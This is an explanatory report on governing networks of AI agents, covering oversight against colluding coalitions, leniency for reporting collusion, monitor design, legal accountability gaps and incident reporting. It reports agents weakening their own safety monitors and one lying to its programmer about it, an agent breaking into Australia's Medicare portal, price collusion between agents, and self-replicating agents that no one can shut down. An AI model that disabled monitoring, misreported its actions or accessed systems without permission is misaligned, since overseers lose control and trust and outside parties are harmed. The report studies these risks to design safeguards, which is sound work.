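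They illustrate this with six factories that take turns, each dumping one load of pollution into one of three lakes. Each factory can reach two lakes, and each lake is within reach of four factories. The fish in a lake die only if it receives four loads. Suppose one agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three.

The first agent can put one load in each lake. Only two of the remaining factories can reach any particular lake, so no lake can end up with more than three loads. The second agent can protect the fish the same way, by spreading its own three loads evenly. Either agent can prevent the harm alone, so the fish die only if both fail. This process has two-oversight, which protects it against a single rogue agent. In general, (k + 1)-oversight protects against k colluding agents, because at least one agent outside the coalition can always stop the harm.

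Mohsen and Naumov prove that if a process can have k-oversight, k agents are enough to provide it. Adding agents strengthens the guarantee only if the decisions are divided so that more agents can prevent the harm. They also give an efficient algorithm that checks whether a suitable division exists and, if so, finds one. In a smaller version with three factories, where two loads in a lake kill its fish, no division of the decisions gives two-oversight.

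In the marketplace, a large payment could require approval from both the buying agent and an independent agent that checks delivery. A fraudulent payment would then go through only if both agents approved it.

An 11-member jury with majority voting doesn't meet even the weakest version of this standard. Suppose the jurors vote in turn, and all 11 vote to expel an honest seller. No juror could have guaranteed a different result, because the other ten could still have provided six votes. If the jury had to be unanimous, each juror could have prevented the expulsion, giving 11-oversight, but no juror could guarantee the expulsion of a dishonest seller. Peer oversight is therefore more useful against harms that refusal can prevent, such as bad payments, than against harms caused by inaction.

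It also requires a complete map of the possible decisions and outcomes. Six factories with two choices each have 64 possible sequences of choices, and 20 factories would have more than a million. A marketplace's operator could map a payment procedure, but could hardly map every negotiation between 1,000 agents. Even with a complete map, the guarantee depends on the honest agent recognising the danger and acting, which it could fail to do if it shares a blind spot with the other agents.

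Checking agents individually does not solve this problem. In a model of agents that hold permissions over shared computing systems, *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) found that separate reviews missed a violation that 10 of 31 possible coalitions could produce. Five agents can form 31 coalitions, counting single agents. For 1,000 agents, the number of coalitions has more than 300 digits, so an operator has to limit what combined permissions allow instead of testing every combination.

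### Getting colluders to report one another

Collusion is difficult to police from outside because its members may be the only ones who know about it, so competition authorities often offer leniency to the first company that confesses. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites a European cartel of truck manufacturers. MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion, while other members received smaller reductions that depended on when and how much they cooperated. The European Commission's fines totalled €2.93 billion.

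Idowu and colleagues propose a similar race for AI agents. The first agent to report a collusive pattern and hand over its logs would escape punishment, and agents that report later would receive smaller benefits.

Suppose two sellers each gain 100 by colluding, the fine is 300, and the operator has a 20% chance of catching them. If both stay silent, each expects to gain 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 40. If the first to report pays no fine and keeps its profit, it gains 100, while a seller that stays silent loses 200 after the fine. Each seller therefore does better by reporting first.

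But a seller that keeps its profit could join one cartel after another and report each one. The operator could take the profit back, but reporting would then earn the seller 0, less than the 40 it expects from mutual silence. A reward of 60, paid from the other seller's fine, would make reporting worthwhile again. It wouldn't give an owner a reason to stage collusion between two of its own agents, because the pair would gain 60 and 100 but pay a fine of 300, and so lose 140 overall.

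Idowu and colleagues also suggest adding dedicated whistleblower agents, so that detection doesn't rely entirely on colluders informing on one another. They consider leniency particularly effective against collusion without an explicit agreement. That seems optimistic, because a seller that has only learned to follow its rivals' price rises may not identify its own behaviour as something to confess. The operator would also find it hard to distinguish collusion from useful cooperation, and overly broad penalties could discourage both.

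Changing how the market works may be more reliable. In an open auction, cartel members can see when one of them breaks the agreement and punish that member immediately. Sealed bids let a member undercut the others without immediate detection, which makes the cartel harder to hold together. This secrecy conflicts with peer policing, since an open record helped DeepMind's agents catch cheats. The marketplace could publish complaints and completed deliveries while keeping current bids hidden.

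### When the centre is the weak point

A central monitor doesn't depend on an honest majority, but it may fail even without a coalition. For example, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two agents on internal coding jobs had weakened its safety monitoring. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), one of them then told the human programmer that it had not done so. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

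OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were trying to evade oversight or were following their instructions too zealously. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the company did not consider these its most severe incidents. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of deliberate sabotage, but they show that an agent with ordinary access to a system can weaken that system's monitoring, whatever the agent's reason. Requiring a second approval for any change to monitoring would give at least one other party the chance to stop a harmful one.

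The monitor's operator may also be dishonest. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) simulated a society of agents from three organisations and ran each arrangement five times. With an honest central host, the agents committed no crimes, and the system blocked 69 attempts. With a cheating host, one agent committed 71 crimes. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints that agents filed about these crimes, but it upheld all 55 false reports and punished innocent agents 55 times.

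When the organisations shared the record instead, no crimes succeeded, even in runs where one organisation cheated. In 79 calls, that organisation's part of the system claimed that the record had admitted its agents' crimes, but the crimes still failed. The simulation shows that a shared record can withstand one dishonest participant, but not how many it could withstand.

### Counting agents or counting owners

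A single central monitor fails if that one monitor is corrupted. An 11-member jury fails only if at least six members are corrupted, and a process with k-oversight only if at least k parts are. If each part independently had a 5% chance of being corrupt, a central monitor would fail 5% of the time, a decision that needed two votes from three monitors would fail 0.7% of the time, and the jury would fail less than once in 100,000 cases.

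Coalitions are dangerous, however, because their members aren't independent. If one company registers 1,000 new agents in the marketplace, it controls half of the 2,000 agents there and wins half of all jury cases. This takeover requires 1,000 corrupted agents but only one corrupt owner. A blind spot shared by many agents could have a similar effect. A distributed design can therefore be as fragile as a central one if identities are easy to create or most of its members are alike.

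To defend itself, the marketplace could select companies instead of agents as jurors, so that the 1,000 new agents counted as a single juror. This would require a registry of owners, and anyone who corrupted the registry could add fake companies to it. Several organisations could keep copies and approve new entries together, but a central body would still have to choose those organisations.

Combining a jury with the operator makes some failures less likely and others more likely. Suppose a coalition has 30% of the votes in the jury pool, and the operator independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt. If expulsion needs approval from both, an honest seller is wrongly expelled in about 0.4% of the cases brought against it. But a dishonest seller escapes if either the jury or the operator protects it, which happens about 12% of the time. Requiring both makes sense for permanent expulsion,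 which can destroy an honest business. For a one-hour suspension, the marketplace should let either the jury or the operator act alone, because a mistake is easy to reverse and neither could block the other's response if it were corrupt.

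## Who is answerable, who holds power, and who can act across organisations

A seller wrongly excluded from a marketplace will want someone to reverse the decision and perhaps pay for the damage. If the marketplace operator expelled it, the seller has a contract with an identifiable company that can pay compensation. If hundreds of buying agents stopped trading with it because of false ratings, each agent's owner can say that its agent made a reasonable choice. Central monitoring creates a party that can be held legally responsible, but it also gives that party a great deal of power.

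### What the operator of a central monitor gains

The marketplace operator logs 50,000 deals a day, from which it could work out what each company pays its suppliers, which sellers are short of stock, and the most a buyer was willing to pay. This information helps the operator find fraud, but it would be just as useful for competing with the sellers if the operator decided to sell its own printers.

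Reid and colleagues point out that once data has passed to another organisation, the original holder can't undo the transfer or control what happens next. Agents also disclose more than their owners intend. Even when told to keep something private, an agent may reveal it while explaining why it turned down an offer. A reader can infer more from a log of many negotiations than from any single message, because the log shows the pattern of refusals and concessions.

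The operator can also suspend a seller, cutting it off from every buyer at once, whereas a seller that a single buying agent distrusts can still trade with hundreds of others. The threat of suspension alone might persuade companies to accept higher fees or hand over more data. Distributed control limits this power because no single participant can shut anyone out, although the jury calculations showed that a large coalition can.

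### Nobody to hold responsible, and nobody able to stop it

Limiting that power may leave nobody in charge. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, divide this problem into two gaps. An accountability gap exists when no one can identify a person or organisation responsible for a system. An incapacitation gap exists when the responsible party is known but can't change or stop the system.

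Finding out who is answerable for a system and being able to stop it are separate problems. If someone anonymously runs a fraudulent agent on an ordinary cloud server, the victims may never learn who it was, but the cloud company can switch the server off. Tornado Cash, a service that pools cryptocurrency payments to hide who paid whom, had the opposite problem. In 2024 a court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the service kept running because nobody can remove its code from the Ethereum blockchain.

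Some AI agents nearly have both gaps. On the platform Spore.fun, agents issue their own cryptocurrency, pay for their own computing and create new agents when their currency's market value passes a threshold. They run in sealed hardware on a network that anyone can join. Hu and Rong report that the agents have produced five generations of offspring, and that even the people who launched them can't inspect them, seize their money or shut them down.

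Hu and Rong argue that most regulation, from licences to prison sentences, works by telling someone what to do. For this to work, regulators must be able to identify that party and detect the relevant conduct, a government must have authority over the party, and the party's obedience must change what the system does. In their view, such regulation fails if any of these conditions is not met.

That is too strong, at least for Tornado Cash. Research that Hu and Rong cite found that sanctions sharply reduced the service's transactions because intermediaries complied, even though the code stayed in place. Governments could not stop the system, but they could make it much less useful by putting pressure on the businesses around it. An agent that trades also needs customers, as well as payment services and computers, many of which have owners a court can find.

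Hu and Rong would instead build rules into the infrastructure, so that a forbidden action fails. A barrier down the middle of a road works this way, whatever the driver intends or knows about the law. They see early examples in the two Ethereum standards that give agents identifiers and hold a customer's payment until an evaluator approves the work. An agent without an identifier can't build up a reputation, and an optional addition can block a job's funding if the agent's reputation is too low.

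These standards help the network more than they help a victim. An agent's identifier does not have to be traceable to a person, so a customer whose payment was wrongly released has a record of the agent but may have no one to sue. Hu and Rong acknowledge that the standards are drafts, that they cover only agents that use them, and that agents may move to a more permissive network.

Building rules into infrastructure also creates new centres of power. Whoever maintains the blockchain's software or makes the sealed hardware decides what agents can do, often with less public accountability than a regulator. Where holders of a cryptocurrency vote on the rules, the richest holders have the most votes. Hu and Rong therefore set four conditions: the rule-makers must have legitimate authority, people must be able to challenge and change the rules, non-programmers must be able to understand them,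 and no group may gain arbitrary power over the rest. They concede that no existing proposal fully meets these conditions. They still argue for going ahead because infrastructure has a small number of identifiable builders, whereas agents may have many owners who are hard to identify.

### From one owner to several to none

The size of the two gaps depends on who governs the network. Suppose the marketplace starts as one company's internal system, then admits other companies, and is finally replaced by agents trading over the open internet without a platform.

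| | One company | Several companies on a marketplace | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can log | The company logs every agent | Each company logs its own agents, and the operator logs what crosses its platform | Each owner logs its own agents and need not share the records |
| Who can sanction | The company restricts or replaces any agent | The operator fines or suspends members under its terms | Other agents refuse to deal, and courts can punish owners they can identify |
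| Who can halt | The company stops everything | The operator halts trade on its platform, and each company stops its own agents | Owners and hosting companies stop what they run, but nobody can stop the whole |
| Who is answerable | The company | Each company for its agents, and the operator for its platform | The owner, if anyone can find it |

When one company is in charge, outsiders know whom to blame, and the company can't easily shift responsibility to its software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But the company also controls the evidence, because it can decide what to log and whom to tell unless the law or a contract requires otherwise.

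When several companies take part, each has only part of the evidence and control. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then notices that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Inside one company, a manager could cancel the order, but here the seller may already have shipped the goods, and the buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. The marketplace operator could reduce such errors by making both agents confirm the terms and their current authority before a deal becomes final.

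On the open internet, there may be no dispute process and often no way to tell who owns an agent. For example, Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could establish only about 17,000 people behind them, or roughly one for every 88 agents.

Technical standards for proving an agent's identity exist, but no widely trusted body issues the proofs. Secure websites once had a similar problem, and an organisation called Let's Encrypt largely solved it by issuing free certificates automatically. Reid and colleagues see no equivalent for agents. Withdrawing a proof is also difficult without a central service that everyone checks. The usual solution is to let proofs expire quickly, which works better for an agent that exists for an hour than for one that runs for a year.

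Stopping a failure that spreads between platforms would require several operators to act together. Stock exchanges and cybersecurity teams have procedures that agent platforms could copy, but according to Reid and colleagues, no standards body has brought the operators together to adopt them. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that halted trade across many platforms and turned out to be wrong. Without that protection, each operator has a reason to wait for another to act.

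### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed current law, but it may not cover most trading agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of the Act's obligations apply only to high-risk systems. These are safety-related parts of certain regulated products, and systems for use in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. An agent that assesses people's creditworthiness, like those in the Santander simulation, would normally be high-risk, while one that sells printers normally would not.

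For high-risk systems, Article 12 requires automatic logging throughout the system's life, and the companies that supply and use the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand and override the system's output, and stop the system. Under Article 73, the supplier must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner for a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

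These obligations are not yet in force. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has delayed those for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The later date is for systems in regulated products.

The three articles rely on every system having a supplier and a user who can comply with them. They don't require anyone to monitor a network of systems with different owners. If 20 banks ran ten lending agents each, every bank would have to log its own agents and be able to stop them, but the articles wouldn't require anyone to combine the 20 sets of logs. The gap in approvals that appears only in the combined data could persist even if every bank complied.

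Since August 2025, a separate part of the Act has required companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. These suppliers may notice patterns across many owners' agents if the agents send their requests through the supplier, but not if owners download a model and run it themselves.

Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the Act suits agents in general, because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that responsibility divides neatly between companies with clear roles. But agents change what they do as they gain tools and interact with other agents. Enforcement is also split between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, which could slow the response to an agent that uses one company's model, another's software and a third's data.

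Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, first published in January 2026 and updated in May, is mainly for organisations that deploy agents. It advises them to limit what an agent can do, keep people accountable for it, and decide which actions need human approval. Reid and colleagues list it among guidance for governing single agents, although they also draw on it for a measure in which companies that share an environment jointly map the data passing between them. The framework therefore offers some help to a network with several owners, but it doesn't give anyone the power to halt the network.

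In the US commitments of September 2026, companies that develop AI agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. This strengthens oversight where one company controls the agents, but a developer's safety team has no authority over another developer's agents, and an auditor normally examines only the company that hired it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover incidents such as OpenAI's agents posting on the German wiki.

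All of these rules can be applied to a network with many owners, but only to one company at a time. None of them creates an overseer for the network, and none has much effect on an agent whose owner is unknown.

### An agent in Australia's Medicare portal

Even an agent with a known owner can do harm that goes unreported for months. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

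| Period in 2026 | Length | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | The agent had broken in, but OpenAI had not yet recorded it |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI had recorded the breach but had not told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 days | OpenAI had sent an email, and Services Australia was checking it |
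| 15 to 19 September | 4 days | Services Australia had confirmed the weakness, but the prime minister's office did not yet know |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs, and may have recorded it slightly before 12 August. It then emailed an address that Services Australia provides for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there read the message for almost 36 hours. In the email, OpenAI said that the agent had read internal program files and settings and created a test file, and that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

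OpenAI was in the strongest position that central monitoring allows, because it owned the agent, held its records and could stop it. But the party harmed was outside the company. Services Australia could repair the portal, but it could not read the agent's transcript or look for other attacks by the same system. Peer checks inside OpenAI's network would not necessarily have helped either, since the portal was not part of that network and had no channel for sending it complaints.

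OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better. It accepted that it should have done more to notify the government promptly, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026).

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate but the company's later cooperation constructive. It also criticised the government's procedures, which worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident like this one. Because AI developers know most about how their models behave, the review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines.

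The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no reporting duty and set no start date. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans a dedicated AI regulator and significant penalties. It hopes to introduce legislation in 2027.

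A similar breach in Europe might also not be clearly covered by the rules. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a system or model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that reaches a live government website during internal training fits neither category well.

When AI agents belong to an identifiable company, there is at least someone to sue. Blycha and colleagues describe a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it made misleading statements about safety. A court has yet to decide the case.

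### Reporting incidents to those who can act

A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had been obliged to report within three days of recording the breach, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the break-in. Reducing the rest of the delay would take a duty to monitor agents while they run, since a deadline that starts at discovery may even give a company a reason to look less hard for breaches.

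Under Article 73 of the AI Act, reports go to public authorities, who would then have to pass the warning on. A rule for agent networks should also require direct notice to the organisation harmed, through a contact point staffed around the clock. The first notice could give only the agent's identity, the time and the systems it touched, and the company could investigate the cause afterwards.

Reid and colleagues recommend that companies in a shared marketplace agree on a joint response plan in advance and be required to share information about incidents. A fault that begins in one company's agents may first do visible damage in another's, as the stolen credentials did at Hugging Face. Companies will hesitate to report incidents if every report can be used against them in court. Regulators could lower penalties for companies that report promptly, much as competition authorities do for the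 first cartel member to confess, while leaving victims free to claim compensation.

OpenAI announced in September that it was developing its own framework for disclosing incidents. Johnston considers voluntary disclosure too limited and would expand existing law. The Medicare case supports his view, because OpenAI was free to choose when and how to tell the agency, and it chose badly.

### Independent assessors inside laboratories

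An outside assessor with access to a laboratory's records can examine evidence that neither the public nor the harmed party has. METR did this when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, but it relied on OpenAI for the transcripts and computing credits.

An assessor is much more independent if the company can't choose which records it receives, block its conclusions or end the arrangement because of an unwelcome finding. Paying the assessor from a common fund would also help, though it would still need the company's cooperation.

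In the Medicare case, an assessor would probably not have found one break-in among billions of runs any sooner than OpenAI did. The assessor could have shortened the 29 days that followed, but only if it had the right to warn Services Australia without OpenAI's permission. An assessor inside one company would also miss most of a failure that involved agents from several companies. Joint investigations need an agreement that lets assessors at different companies compare records.

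### Watching less and revealing it later

An operator can monitor a market without reading everything in it. Reid and colleagues describe a method in which an agent handles placeholders instead of real names or birth dates, and separate software inserts the real values only for recipients permitted to see them. The marketplace's monitoring software could similarly look for synchronised prices among companies identified only by code, and staff would learn the companies' names only after a measure crossed its threshold.

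The operator could also keep the monitoring staff separate from any business that trades in the market, delete routine records after a fixed period, and let outsiders audit who had looked up what.

Coded identities protect companies better in large markets than in small ones. If one company sells 40% of all printers, its rivals and the operator will recognise it from the quantities alone. Short storage periods make slow harms harder to prove. The best compromise is probably to keep detailed records for a short time and totals of prices for much longer, because totals reveal less about each company but can still expose years of collusion.

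### Appeal against exclusion

Suppose the operator suspends 200 sellers a month and one in ten is innocent. If an appeal takes 30 days, the 20 innocent sellers lose a total of 600 days of trade. If it takes two days, they lose 40. The operator could let everyone keep trading until their appeal ends, but even with two-day appeals, the 180 guilty sellers would trade for a total of 360 more days.

For suspected fraud, the operator could let sellers trade during an appeal but hold buyers' payments until the goods arrive. This would let innocent sellers keep most of their business while leaving fraudulent ones little to steal. Holding payments doesn't work for collusion, because the buyer receives the goods and the harm is in the price. The operator could instead limit price changes during the appeal.

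An appeal gives the seller little protection if the operator judges its own decision, so someone outside the operator's staff should decide it. The seller needs to know the accusation and enough of the evidence to answer it. The operator can disclose the deals it considers suspicious while keeping its exact alarm thresholds secret. A jury drawn from a vetted pool could hear the case, provided the seller's competitors don't sit on it.

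Peer sanctions are harder to appeal. No one can order hundreds of independent buying agents to trust a seller again. A reputation service can correct a false rating and notify the agents that read it, but copies may survive on the open internet, and an agent can refuse to deal without giving a reason.

### Attaching sanctions to owners

Peer sanctions would be more effective if they followed an agent's owner from one identity to the next. According to Blycha and colleagues, current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or under what legal authority it acts. They call this the legal attribution gap, and propose combining a registry of owners with machine-readable legal terms that software checks whenever an agent acts.

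The seller that could steal 80 and return under a new name might belong to an owner who runs 20 such agents, each earning 5 per period. Suspending only that agent for a period would cost the owner 5, while suspending all 20 would cost 100. Suspending them all would make the theft unprofitable even before a court orders the owner to return the money. But a false accusation against one agent would also cost an honest owner 100 instead of 5, so a coalition could do more damage with false ratings. It would be safer for peers to restrict only the agent at first, and for the operator to extend the sanction to the owner after checking the evidence.

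Owners could avoid this by setting up a separate company for each agent, with no money in it. A deposit or compulsory insurance would ensure that something was left for victims to claim. Insurance would also matter if the law made owners liable for all harm their agents cause, even when the owners had not been careless. Blycha and colleagues warn that such liability could discourage companies from using agents at all unless they can manage and insure the risk.

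When several companies contribute to a harm, courts also have to decide how to divide the compensation among them. Suppose the nine companies behind the twelve printer sellers overcharge customers by $90,000, and three of them go bankrupt. If each company owes only an equal share, customers recover $60,000. If each is liable for the whole $90,000, customers can recover all of it from the other six, at $15,000 each. The second rule protects customers better and gives every company a reason to watch for collusion. But it is harsh on a small company whose agent only followed the market, so a court might reserve it for companies that ignored a warning.

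None of this gives an owner the ability to stop its agent. Hu and Rong make this objection to a proposal for companies that people own and AI agents operate. They argue that the owners provide someone to sue, but suing them does not halt software that runs beyond their control, and the owners may take the blame for a system they can't alter.

The marketplace could deal with both gaps by admitting an agent only if a registered owner accepts liability for it and can stop it. It could also test the stop mechanism at random, both on the agent and on any others it has started. An owner that failed would lose access until it fixed the fault. Agents on the open internet could avoid the test by staying out of the marketplace, but then they would not reach its customers.
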